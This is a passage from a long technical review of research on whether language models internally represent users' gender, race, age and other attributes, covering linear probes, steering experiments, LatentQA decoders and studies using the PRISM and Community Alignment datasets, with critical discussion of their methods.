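| Model, stated group, cued group | Probe: stated | Probe: cued | Direct answer: stated | Indirect answers: stated | Indirect answers: cued |
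|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Black, Hispanic | 24 | 74 | 18 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemma, non-binary, female | 37 | 60 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Llama, White, Asian | 43 | 54 | 100 | 80 | 7 |
| Llama, female, male | 55 | 39 | 98 | 54 | 6 |

For White users, the probe on Llama predicts "Asian" more often than "White", but Llama answers correctly every time these users ask for their race. In its indirect answers, Llama identifies them as White 80% of the time and as Asian 7% of the time. Llama therefore relies on something other than what the probe measures to answer these questions. Even with neutral topics, the probe assigns a quarter of self-declared White users to the Asian group, so part of the error does not come from stereotypes.

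Gemma's answers are less consistent. For users who said they were non-binary, stereotypically female topics raised the share of indirect answers that treated them as women from 13.5% to 26.3%. This is fairly good evidence that cues can override a stated attribute in the model's behaviour. Gemma's direct answers about race are harder to explain as a mistaken inference. It correctly named Black users' race 72% of the time after neutral topics but only 34% of the time after stereotypically White ones, when it mostly stopped naming any race. The probe still predicted "Black" 97% of the time after those stereotypically White topics.

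### Steering towards the right group

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models. While each model answered the test questions, they steered ten of its later layers along the probe's weights for the desired class.

For users who had stated an attribute, steering towards the stated group usually worked. In its indirect answers, Gemma identified men as men 81% of the time after stereotypically female topics, up from 46%. When Asian users asked OLMo for their race after stereotypically Black topics, steering raised the rate at which it gave their race from 0.4% to 97%. But Llama named Hispanic users' ethnicity less often when steered towards it, and the non-binary group was the most probable next word for only 53% to 55% of Llama's non-binary users, below the 77% that the paper gives as its minimum.

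More mentions of a group are also a questionable sign of success, because the probe's direction may push the model towards words from the introductions. When the team steered Gemma too strongly towards "male" in a story about the user's hobby, the text became repetitive and kept returning to being "a successful son". "A son" is one of the nine phrases male users introduced themselves with in the probe's training data. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma wrote a coherent story about a man called Michael in his garden, so the steering does more than insert a word. But the direction seems to include some of that vocabulary as well as whatever represents the user.

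Steering worked much less well when the user had not stated a group. The team steered towards "no information", hoping to stop the model from assuming one. The share of Llama's answers that named the cued group instead rose from 34% to 42% for Hispanic cues and from 26% to 32% for Asian ones. Only Gemma's answers about gender clearly improved, with the share falling by five to seven points. One likely reason is that the "no information" class consisted of greetings such as "Hi" and "How are you doing?". Adding the direction for a greeting doesn't remove what the model has inferred about the user from later messages, whereas directional ablation is at least meant to remove it.

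### When the user changes in mid-conversation

A small experiment in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* replaces the user partway through a conversation, whereas the clashing conversations keep the same user and change the apparent group. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 conversations in which a user announces that someone else is taking over and 48 in which the new user starts typing without an announcement. The first two user messages come from one age group and the next three from another. Each set has four conversations for each ordered pair of groups. The author counted how many turns passed before the age probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.2 3B predicted the new user's group.

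After an announcement, the probe's prediction changed almost at once, as it did for the mother who asked for dinosaur activities. Without one, the change took between zero and two further turns on average, depending on the new user's age. In one of these conversations, a child asks for a story about a brontosaurus who learns to fly, and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. The topic changes along with the user, so a probe that only tracked the topic of recent messages would adapt just as fast. Such a probe would do badly on users who say who they are and then discuss something stereotypical of another group, which is roughly what happened with Gemma's probes.

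Whenever the user changed to an adolescent, the probe predicted "adolescent" immediately, whether or not the change was announced. This may be an artefact of the probe predicting "adolescent" for a mixture of childish and adult text. In an unannounced change from child to adult, it was still predicting "adolescent" after the adult's second message. With so few conversations, one model and one layer, the experiment can't show whether the probe was detecting an adolescent or responding to mixed text. It does show that the probe's age prediction can change after the first message.

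The author also asked Llama directly for the user's age group, using the conversations used to train the probes. It overwhelmingly answered "child". Steering it towards the correct group made its answers more accurate, but they were otherwise much less accurate than the probe's.

### From stated attributes to names, jobs and tastes

Training a probe on harder statements can make it less dependent on topics and single words. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 prompts in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that responded to "rich" wherever it appeared would misclassify this user's class. The team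 translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages and added 500 ordinary questions that reveal nothing about the user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used four open models: Mistral's Magistral 24B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The probes read the last token of the prompt, with no added sentence about the user. They report AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC across the three attributes was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo. The best layer was halfway through Magistral but close to the end of Qwen3 (layer 33 of 40).

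The probes also worked on deliberately confusing prompts, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". In another, a user who is six months pregnant says a poor Black man gave up his seat for her. The user's gender is only implied, and the words describing the man suggest the wrong answer.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes, without retraining, to users who state none of the three attributes:

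- **Names.** Users gave one of the most common American first or last names. For Magistral, AUC was 0.989 for the gender usually associated with the first name and 0.984 for the race associated with the last name.
- **Jobs.** Users mentioned one of 50 occupations. The probed gender rose with the share of women in the job, with rank correlations of 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Correlations between probed class and hourly wages were lower, at 0.40, 0.70 and 0.43.
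- **Tastes and possessions.** Users mentioned things such as opera, a minivan or a steak, from a list of 59 items that 398 Americans had rated for an earlier study. GPT-OSS's probes ranked pairs of items as the raters did 80% of the time for gender and race, and 68% for class. For what clothes and music suggest about class, agreement was 51% and 53%, which is close to chance.

So probes trained only on stated attributes also respond to implied ones, at least when the cue is strong. The result is especially clear for names, since names like Connor and Jamal share no obvious topic with the training statements.

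The evidence that these directions affect answers comes mostly from forced guesses. Steering along the race direction shifted the model's guess about where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria, and steering along the gender direction shifted its guess at a first name between Luna and Max. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for effects on advice by putting a sport in the system prompt, as a saved memory about the user, and asking GPT-5 and GPT-OSS to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one.

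GPT-5 chose the male job 82.7% of the time for users with male-associated sports and 62.5% of the time for those with female-associated ones. (The chart's caption describes these figures as the share of choices that fit the stereotype, which would make the gap 45 points instead of 20.) The evidence seems too weak to support the paper's claim that the effect is equivalent to stating one's gender, because GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests that stated a gender, and the comparison figures, 68.1% and 61.8%, come from GPT-OSS.

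A sport could also affect career advice without any inference about gender, since someone who boxes may well suit a more physical job. The team's test with names partly avoids this problem, because a first name has little bearing on which sport suits someone except through what it suggests about the person. In that test, GPT-OSS recommended dance and zumba twice as often to users with female names, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male names. But the researchers didn't cancel the movement along the gender direction to see whether these differences disappeared. They couldn't do this for GPT-5, because OpenAI does not release its weights.

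### Association or inference

"Nurse" and "woman" occur together so often in text that any language model will represent them as related. If a probe learns a direction from "I'm a woman" and then responds to "I'm a nurse", the model may have inferred that the user is probably a woman, or its representation of the word "nurse" may have a component along that direction regardless of who the nurse is.

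The graded results for jobs fit both explanations. Someone inferring gender from a job would be more confident about a nanny than about a journalist, and so would a system that only reproduced how often each job appears near words for women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.80 between OLMo's probed gender for a job and the share of women among people with that job in a sample of its training text. They also note that the earlier study on which they based their list of items had found similar cultural patterns in classical word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and so contain no representation of a user.

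This makes word counts, the usual text baseline, too weak for experiments on transfer. A word-count classifier trained on "I'm a woman" learns nothing about "nanny", so it would fail on implied attributes even if the probe used only word associations. A classifier that uses fixed word vectors, trained on the same statements and tested on the same cues, would be a fairer comparison. A related study, *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, tested probes that detect whether a prompt mentions demographics in passing or as relevant to a decision. On prompts from a different generator, the probes reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.82 for word counts and about 0.71 for ready-made text embeddings.

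The best control for separating association from inference would keep the cue but change the person it describes, as in "I work as a nanny" and "My neighbour works as a nanny". Viégas and Wattenberg used this control with cars. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built the distinction into their training for stated attributes, but their prompts with names, jobs and tastes all describe the user, as do the templates of Neplenbroek and colleagues.

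Some probes would probably fail. In the comments on *What gives you away*, its author reports that mentioning a sister or brother shifts the probes' estimate of the user's gender towards the relative's gender. However, the probes classify a user who says "I have a husband" as female, so phrasing also matters. They were trained on the conversations from Chen and colleagues, which did not systematically contrast the user with other people.

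*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) offers a more direct method. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", its probes first identify the names and occupations, then use a separate part of the activations to match each occupation to a person. In chat, this could test whether the model attaches "nanny" to the user or to the neighbour. Testing for gender would need a further step, because the text never mentions it.

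Even a probe that passed this test might not explain the answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B requests in writing styles associated with men or women and signed them with male or female names. A probe could identify the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. The style changed the model's answers, but the name did not. If the style worked by making the model infer the user's gender, the name should have had a similar effect. Style may therefore influence answers directly. It could also be that a signature gives this small model too little evidence of gender, since the probe was less accurate on names.

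Models may also represent stated and implied attributes differently. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained separate probes on direct mentions of patients' race and on indirect ones, such as a language or a country. The two kinds of probe identified only partly overlapping sets of neurons. The direct probes picked out general words for racial groups, while the indirect probe for White patients picked out Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the data. A probe trained on such cues can be accurate on that dataset while having learned very little about race.

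Most of the cues in these experiments are much stronger than those in ordinary chat, where people rarely mention miso soup, K-pop and a cultural festival close together. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that models are considerably worse at inferring who the user is from realistic conversations than from stereotyped ones.

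## Probes tested on real users who reported their demographics

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* uses realistic conversations from two public datasets in which paid participants chatted with language models and described themselves in a survey. The team, which includes the three researchers behind the template conversations, used only the conversations in English. Participants very rarely mentioned their demographics while chatting, so nearly all the user attributes are implied, and their true values come from the survey.

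PRISM has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose their topics, although the organisers asked for something controversial in 2,438 conversations and something related to the participant's values in 2,460. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. Three quarters of those conversations start with one of 560 preset messages, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

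In PRISM, where users chose their own topics, their choices correlated with their demographics. Younger users talked more about job searches and older users more about elections. Women talked more about recipes and travel, men more about AI and sport, and women and non-binary users more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. The same test wasn't possible on the Community Alignment Dataset because participants received the preset messages at random.

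### Telling the groups apart

The team gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and asked it to pick one option for each of seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial subjects.

| Attribute | Majority baseline | Kimi K2.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
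| Gender | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 58.3 | -1.0 |
| Religion | 59.9 | 58.8 | -1.1 |
| Age | 52.8 | 50.5 | -2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 68.4 | -4.8 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.0 | -26.7 |

These are micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal the percentage of correct guesses when there is exactly one guess per conversation. The majority baseline is the score for always guessing the largest group. Kimi beat this baseline only for English proficiency and gender, though it beat random guessing for everything except education. It guessed "male", "white" and "18–34" too often and never guessed 55 or over. The team had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may understate what it can infer.

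A model can score below the majority baseline and still have learned to distinguish groups to some extent. For example, a model that correctly identified 80% of PRISM's white users and half of everyone else would be right 72% of the time, just under the 73.2% baseline for ethnicity.

Macro F1 deals with this by giving every group equal weight. For each group, precision $P$ is the share of guesses naming that group that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of its members that the model finds. The group's score is

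$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

and macro F1 is the average over groups. Always naming the largest gender group in PRISM gives that group a precision of 0.498 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.66. The other two groups score 0, and macro F1 is only 0.22.

The team trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using the activation at the conversation's last token, and scored them with macro F1. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a participant's habits. For most attributes, the probes did slightly better than both random guessing and the majority baseline in some of the later layers. Gemma's scores on the Community Alignment Dataset were mostly below 0.3, and the highest score for either model on either dataset was around 0.4.

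A second set of probes had the easier task of telling apart two equally large groups, often from opposite extremes, such as PRISM users aged 18–24 and those over 55. The best of these probes scored about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The highest scores were for English proficiency, which shows directly in how people write. A text baseline of the kind Garg recommends might predict proficiency just as well, but the team compared its probes only with random guessing and the majority baseline.

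These two models therefore seem unlikely to contain a detailed, accurate representation of the user that a linear probe can read. An inaccurate representation is harder to rule out, because the probes learned to predict users' survey answers rather than what the models had inferred about them.

The PRISM conversations may also be too short. The examples the team prints have two user messages each. Zaman and Garimella, whose language model did much better on gender and country, found most of the signal for those traits in the first 5% of a user's history, which is still more than fifty messages for an average history.

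### How much of the advice depends on topic

To see what changes a model's answers, the team appended 250 questions about salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations. In one question, the user has a job offer in public relations and asks what starting salary to request. Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen3.6 27B often gave significantly different average answers to different demographic groups, but the differences were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

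The team separated topic from group by comparing pairs of PRISM users. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two users with the same topic and the same group still differ by almost $1,500. A change of topic adds between $173 and $184 to that difference, while a change of group adds only $3 to $14. Topic also matters more than group for the other models and kinds of question, but most of the variation comes from neither. Details of the conversations could explain some of it, since PRISM sorts them into only 22 broad topics.

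The team also ran regressions that predict a model's advice from the topic, the user's attributes, and measures such as politeness, emotion, readability and length. In the salary regressions on the Community Alignment Dataset, the average topic coefficient was about 20 times as large as the average demographic coefficient. For Llama, the regression explained 77.5% of the variation in recommended salaries. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about budget travel or job searches lowered it. Two conversations share a topic here only if they begin with the same preset message, word for word.

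The pattern is weaker in PRISM. For salaries, the average topic coefficient was 6.4 times the demographic one for Llama and 4.5 times for Gemma, but only 1.4 times for Qwen. In the regression for Qwen's political answers, topic had no weight.

The team concludes that topic partly acts as a proxy for demographic group, and reports as confirmation that adding topic to the regressions reduces the influence of demographic features by 14.4% on average. This isn't very convincing, and the comparison of pairs is better evidence. Topic can only stand in for group if the two are correlated, as they are in PRISM, where people chose their topics. Random assignment should mostly prevent this correlation in the Community Alignment Dataset. Yet in the published figures, the reduction averages about 7% for PRISM and about 20% for the Community Alignment Dataset. Some of the reduction probably comes from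 the regression method, because strong predictors leave less unexplained variation for weak ones to fit by chance.

The team tried a simple remedy, using the system prompt to tell Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases based on user characteristics and to keep their advice fair. The number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 for political answers, but stayed at 12 for salaries and 10 for benefits. These results fit the topic explanation, since an instruction to ignore the user's age would not help if a salary recommendation fell because the conversation was about a job search.

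### Directions that mix group and topic

A common way to find a direction for a user attribute is to average the activations from two groups of users and take the difference. Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is the sum of a part $a_g$ that depends on the user's group, a part $c_t$ that depends on the topic, and noise that averages out. If $p_1(t)$ and $p_2(t)$ are the shares of each group's conversations on topic $t$, then the difference between the averages is

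$$(a_1 - a_2) + \sum_t \big[p_1(t) - p_2(t)\big]\, c_t.$$

The researcher wants to measure the first term. The second depends only on what the two groups talk about. If 30% of women's conversations and 10% of men's are about cooking, and the rest are about one other topic, the second term is $0.2\,(c_{\text{cooking}} - c_{\text{other}})$, even if the model represents nothing about gender and the first term is zero. A probe that only detects cooking would then correctly classify 60% of an equal mix of men and women.

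Intervening on the model doesn't solve the problem. Young PRISM users talk more about job searches, and mentioning a job search lowers the salary the model recommends. A direction computed as "young minus old" would therefore partly represent job searches, and steering along it could lower the recommendation for that reason alone. The result would look like evidence that the model infers the user's age and uses it. Activation patching between a young user's conversation and an old user's could mislead in the same way.

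An experiment by Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, shows how large the effect can be. They computed directions for ten concepts unrelated to users by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for each one. They did this once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic cluster. With the skewed examples, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's own direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering became 46% less effective, and removing the topic component restored its effectiveness.

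No single topic dominates PRISM, since the largest cluster contains only about a tenth of the conversations. But judging by the probes, the demographic signal in these conversations is also weak, so even a mild difference in topics between groups could make up much of a probe's direction. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing groups within each topic, or by training a probe on some topics and testing it on others.

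### The same group, different cues

Choosing a different cue can change the topic, among other things. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared cues directly in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models the same 1,666 questions with six kinds of cue to the user's age, gender or race, then counted significant differences between groups across 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt led to a difference in only one combination, a real conversation from PRISM in nine, and an outright statement by the user in 20.

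The answers were highly correlated across cues (0.91 to 0.96), presumably because they depend far more on the question than on the user. The conclusions about groups were much less stable. Real conversations produced a difference between groups in nine combinations, but at least one other cue produced exactly the same difference in only two of them. For judgements of fault in personal disputes and for political writing, stating the user's race reversed the pattern between Black and white users that conversation histories often produced.

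Some of the nine differences may come from the topics of the conversations. Only five PRISM conversations represented each group, and the team did not control their topics. When thousands of answers are based on the same five conversations, a chance difference in topic can produce a statistically significant result.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that models do not connect a name or a conversation history to their internal representation of a stated group. This is a hypothesis, because they measured only the models' answers and not their activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, trained on stated attributes, did respond to names. The models may therefore represent stated and implied attributes similarly but use the implied ones less. In either case, components that researchers locate with pairs such as "I am a woman" and "I am a man" may have little effect in ordinary conversations.

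In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, three models were asked to classify each user's race and, separately, to give the user advice. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the classification predicted the advice, and more strongly than the race that the demographic cue was meant to signal. For GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the coefficient was $1,239 for the inferred race and $238 for the intended one. This is only a correlation between answers to two different prompts, but it is a reason to look for the attribute the model infers as well as the true one.

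OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from African-American English, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The dialect seems to have affected OLMo 2's advice without any inference about race, or at least without one that appeared in its output.

### A profile compared with a conversation

How a model receives facts about its user may matter even when the facts are the same. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, for each of 1,000 respondents. The models received either a profile listing six attributes, such as age, education and occupation, or a synthetic conversation about careers or investments containing the same facts.

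They then measured how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own answers to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. The rate is about 50% when people are compared with others in their group. The models averaged 66.2% with profiles and 43.8% with conversations, which suggests that a list of attributes makes them give the answers of a stereotypical member of the group.

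The conversations can also state a user's attributes, so this does not compare stated attributes with implied ones. In the example Zhong and colleagues print, the user begins by saying he is 57, does clerical work in Serbia and has "only post-secondary non-tertiary schooling". Of the six attributes, only his social class and immigration status are left to infer. The instructions also differed. With a profile, the model had to give personalised responses as a chatbot, while with a conversation, it had to adopt the user's perspective.

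A test of conversation length partly answers the second objection. The instructions stayed the same as the conversation grew, so different instructions can't explain why GPT-5.1's rate for career conversations fell to 23.6% after five turns. The rate had been 85.1% after one turn and 80.5% after three, about the same as with a profile (81.3%). DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 61.6% after one turn to 36.6% after five, while Qwen2.5 72B's barely changed.

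A model's answers can move away from the group's typical answers without moving closer to the individual's, as random answers would. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. For GPT-5.1, this was 0.613 with a profile, 0.539 with a career conversation, 0.574 with an investment conversation and 0.584 with no information about the user. Both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were less accurate with either conversation than with no information. In a check on 80 real PRISM conversations, three of four models gave answers further from the group's typical ones, but the check did not test whether those answers were closer to what the users think.

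## Decoders trained to answer questions about the user

The PRISM probes learned to predict users' survey answers. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce instead aimed to decode the model's beliefs about the user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to use the original model's activations to answer questions about the user, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

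### Measuring what the model believes

Choi and colleagues measure a revealed belief by continuing the conversation with an ordinary question whose answer depends on the attribute. If the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model's answer is an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, acts as the judge. For each answer it gets a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the assistant assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. The team repeats this with the options in different orders and averages the judge's probabilities over $N$ answers and $m$ orderings:

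$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}(a).$$

The revealed belief is the value $a$ with the highest average probability. Suppose a user asks what to wear to a wedding. One answer recommends a dress, and the judge gives "female" a probability of 0.9. Another recommends smart clothes in general, and the judge gives "female" 0.3. The average for "female" is 0.6.

The follow-up question can produce the belief it is meant to reveal. When the team added "Write a story about me in 3rd person" to PRISM conversations, the main character was almost always a woman. They eventually found two requests without a heavy bias, for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about the user and for a hypothetical obituary, but these worked only for gender and only on the 8B model. They found no usable question for any other attribute, or for any attribute on the 70B model.

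This is a serious limit, because a measure of the model's belief would be most useful in real conversations with weak cues. Even the two requests that worked force the model to invent a person. A model with no view of the user's gender would still have to pick one to write the obituary. Choi and colleagues kept only conversations where both requests gave the same gender, which helps, but the model could default to the same gender for both because the requests are similar.

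They set two tests for a method that claims to extract a user model. Consistency means that the method's output matches the revealed belief. Control means that changing the activations so that its output goes from "female" to "male" also changes the language model's behavior, such as which formal outfits it recommends. They acknowledge that a method could pass both tests without finding a unique or "true" representation of the user.

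### How LatentQA works

The decoders use a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, developed for answering open-ended questions about activations. It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a conversation and save its activations at chosen tokens.
2. Take a second copy of the model, the decoder, and give it a row of placeholder question marks, one per saved activation, followed by a question in plain English.
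3. While the decoder processes this prompt, overwrite its activations at the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Train the decoder to give the right answer. Only the decoder changes, through a small set of added weights.

Unlike a linear probe, which has a fixed list of possible outputs, a decoder accepts any question, so researchers can ask it about attributes that were not in its training data.

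The choice of tokens in the first step matters because some activations would let the decoder answer by reading the prompt. In a typical example from Pan and colleagues, an instruction tells the model to be a pirate and the user then asks what colour the sky is. The residual stream at the word "pirate" still contains the vector for that word, so a decoder with access to it could get the right answer from the word itself. Pan and colleagues therefore often supplied only the activations from the question. The word "pirate" does not appear there, but attention heads have already copied information about the instruction into the question's activations.

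Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to users. In their main dataset, SynthSys, a system prompt reveals an attribute of the user, as in "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." The user then asks a question, such as how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, so it can recover how often the user exercises only if the model has carried that information into those activations.

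SynthSys covers 80 attributes with between 3 and 20 values each. The team kept a system prompt and question pair only if the model's revealed belief matched the system prompt. Because models assume some things about users by default, such as that they are American, the team also required the system prompt to raise the average probability of the matching value by at least one percentage point. This margin is small enough that a system prompt that barely changed the model's default could still pass.

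| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 399,232 | 421,632 |
| Pairs after filtering | 78,964 | 109,514 |
| Share kept | 20% | 26% |

The model's answers showed the right belief in at most about a quarter of cases, even when the system prompt revealed the attribute and the question was written to depend on it. Some of the discarded pairs were poor examples. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 then rechecked the remaining pairs and wrote questions and answers about each one to train the decoder.

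The team tested whether the decoders could answer questions about six attributes held out of training: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status.

### From synthetic prompts to real conversations

The decoders were tested on three datasets, each less like the training data than the one before. The first was the six held-out attributes in SynthSys. In the second, SelfDescribe, users imply their gender, country, occupation or religion through stereotypical self-descriptions, such as saying they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae. No system prompt reveals these attributes. The third was PRISM.

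On attributes held out of their training, decoders generally matched or beat an open-ended direct question to the model. The exceptions were SelfDescribe's country, occupation and religion, which each have more than 60 possible values. Decoders trained on all 80 attributes also beat linear probes trained on the same data. This comparison favours the decoders, because each probe received one layer's activations at only the last five tokens of the prompt, while the decoder received those at every token of the user's message.

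Direct multiple-choice questions were harder for the decoders to beat, and often did well on the 8B model. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because that model's training did not teach it to refuse very reliably. The decoders had the clearest advantage on gender.

On PRISM, the 8B decoder identified users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. Kimi K2.6 reached a similar 58.6% by reading PRISM conversations as text, though on a different selection of conversations. The decoder matched the 8B model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender. A probe trained on revealed beliefs would be a fairer comparison. The team trained one, but bases its conclusion on the probe trained on true gender.

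A score of 73% is less impressive if the model infers the same gender for most users. If its infoboxes and obituaries described a man in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always answered "male" would score nearly as high.

The 70B decoder identified users' true gender with 47% accuracy, compared with 26% for an open-ended direct question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that direct questions become less reliable as models become more capable. That may be right, but 47% is no better than always guessing PRISM's largest gender group, which would be correct about half the time. The decoder leads because the direct questions did so badly. With so few options, a score of 6% probably means that the model was avoiding "male" and "female" altogether.

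PRISM is also the only one of the three test sets that can show whether a decoder tracks the model's belief or the user's true attribute. The team filtered SynthSys and SelfDescribe to keep only examples where the two agree, so a decoder would score equally well on them whichever it tracked. The evidence that these decoders follow the model's beliefs rather than the facts therefore comes from only one attribute on one model.

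### Reading without steering

To test control, Choi and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the activations it received. Suppose a SelfDescribe user appears to be Swiss and the target is Lebanon. GPT-5.1 wrote ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user, and the team changed the activations $h$ in 20 small steps, each of which increased

$$\log p_{\text{decoder}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, h).$$

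They then put the changed activations back into the original model and measured its revealed belief again.

One decoder read a single middle layer (layer 15 of the 8B model), and another read every layer. They read user attributes about equally well. With the all-layer decoder, steering also worked for most pairs of values. When the steering target was a different gender, the decoder's answer changed almost at once, and the model's belief about the user's gender changed more gradually. With the single-layer decoder, the decoder's answer changed just as readily, but the model's behaviour changed much less.

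This happened in the worked example with the directions $w$ and $u$, where a probe read one direction and later layers used another. If a tool like Chen and colleagues' dashboard relied on a single-layer decoder, a user who corrected "female" to "male" would see the display change while the answers stayed mostly the same.

The most likely reason the single-layer decoder steered poorly is that a decoder can find the right answer in parts of the activations that have little effect on the model's own output. There are two other possible explanations. Changing layer 15 leaves the earlier layers alone, and attention heads there may already have copied the original information to later tokens. The all-layer decoder also has about 30 times as many trainable parameters. But access to every layer isn't enough for good steering. The team trained a third decoder that read the keys and values at every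 layer, which are the vectors attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens. It read attributes about as well as the other decoders but steered as poorly as the single-layer one.

Training data also affected reading and steering differently. Decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' general dataset, which was not designed around users, read SelfDescribe almost perfectly and PRISM about as well as the specialised decoders, but they steered much worse. Skipping the filter for revealed beliefs made the decoders worse at reading but barely changed their steering. Choi and colleagues have no explanation for this.

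Their third measure, decoder-control alignment, is meant to show whether the decoder's answer and the model's behaviour change together. At each of the 20 steps, they multiply the decoder's probability for the target value by the model's, then average the products. The all-layer decoder scored well for gender and worse for other attributes. The measure is a little odd because it rewards high probabilities as well as agreement. If both probabilities were 0.5 at every step, the decoder and the model would agree perfectly but score only 0.25.

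These tests also measure a narrow range of behaviour. For gender, they measure the probability of each gender word after the model has begun an infobox with "gender =", which is close to asking the model directly for the user's gender. Success on this test shows that the changed activations alter the model's guess about the user, but not that they alter the advice the user gets.

### The decoder's own guesses

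A decoder, unlike a linear probe, is a language model with billions of weights, and it can draw its own conclusions. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about a later version of the method, gives the example of a model that may have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics could combine those clues and report "Irish".

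In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained LatentQA decoders on Pan and colleagues' data and asked them factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, with the original text instead of the activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time on average. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction was as accurate as using the decoder on most of the tasks. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from it.

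Li and colleagues' next experiment comes closer to implied attributes. They invented people with attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and trained a model on their biographies. The decoder then read that model's activations on a prompt containing a person's name. When the invented facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the names, the decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts to break this link and trained the model on the shuffled versions, accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder had mostly inferred its answers from the name, not from what the other model had learned.

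In the reverse experiment, the decoder learned about fictional people that the model under study had never encountered. The model's activations could not contain information about these people's favourite foods, yet the decoder named the right food 45% of the time. It had recognised the names and answered from its own training.

This objection largely doesn't apply to Choi and colleagues' results on SynthSys. Nobody could work out how often a user exercises from a question about calories, so the decoder must get that from the activations. But the system prompt supplied the attribute, and usually more or less stated it. On SelfDescribe and PRISM, the user only implies the attribute, and the decoder receives activations from the messages that contain the cues, so it could recover those cues and make its own inference.

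The decoder's answers match the model's belief better than they match the truth, but that doesn't show that the decoder reads the belief from the activations either. The decoder began as a copy of the same model and probably has the same stereotypes. If Llama assumes that people who ask about Linux are men, a copy of Llama that reconstructs the question from the activations will assume so too, and the two will agree even when both are wrong. A useful baseline would be a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but given the text of the user's message instead of its activations. Choi and colleagues don't include this baseline. They do have some evidence that the decoders read the model's belief, since the decoders' answers also followed the model's behaviour when the team edited individual neurons and left the text unchanged.

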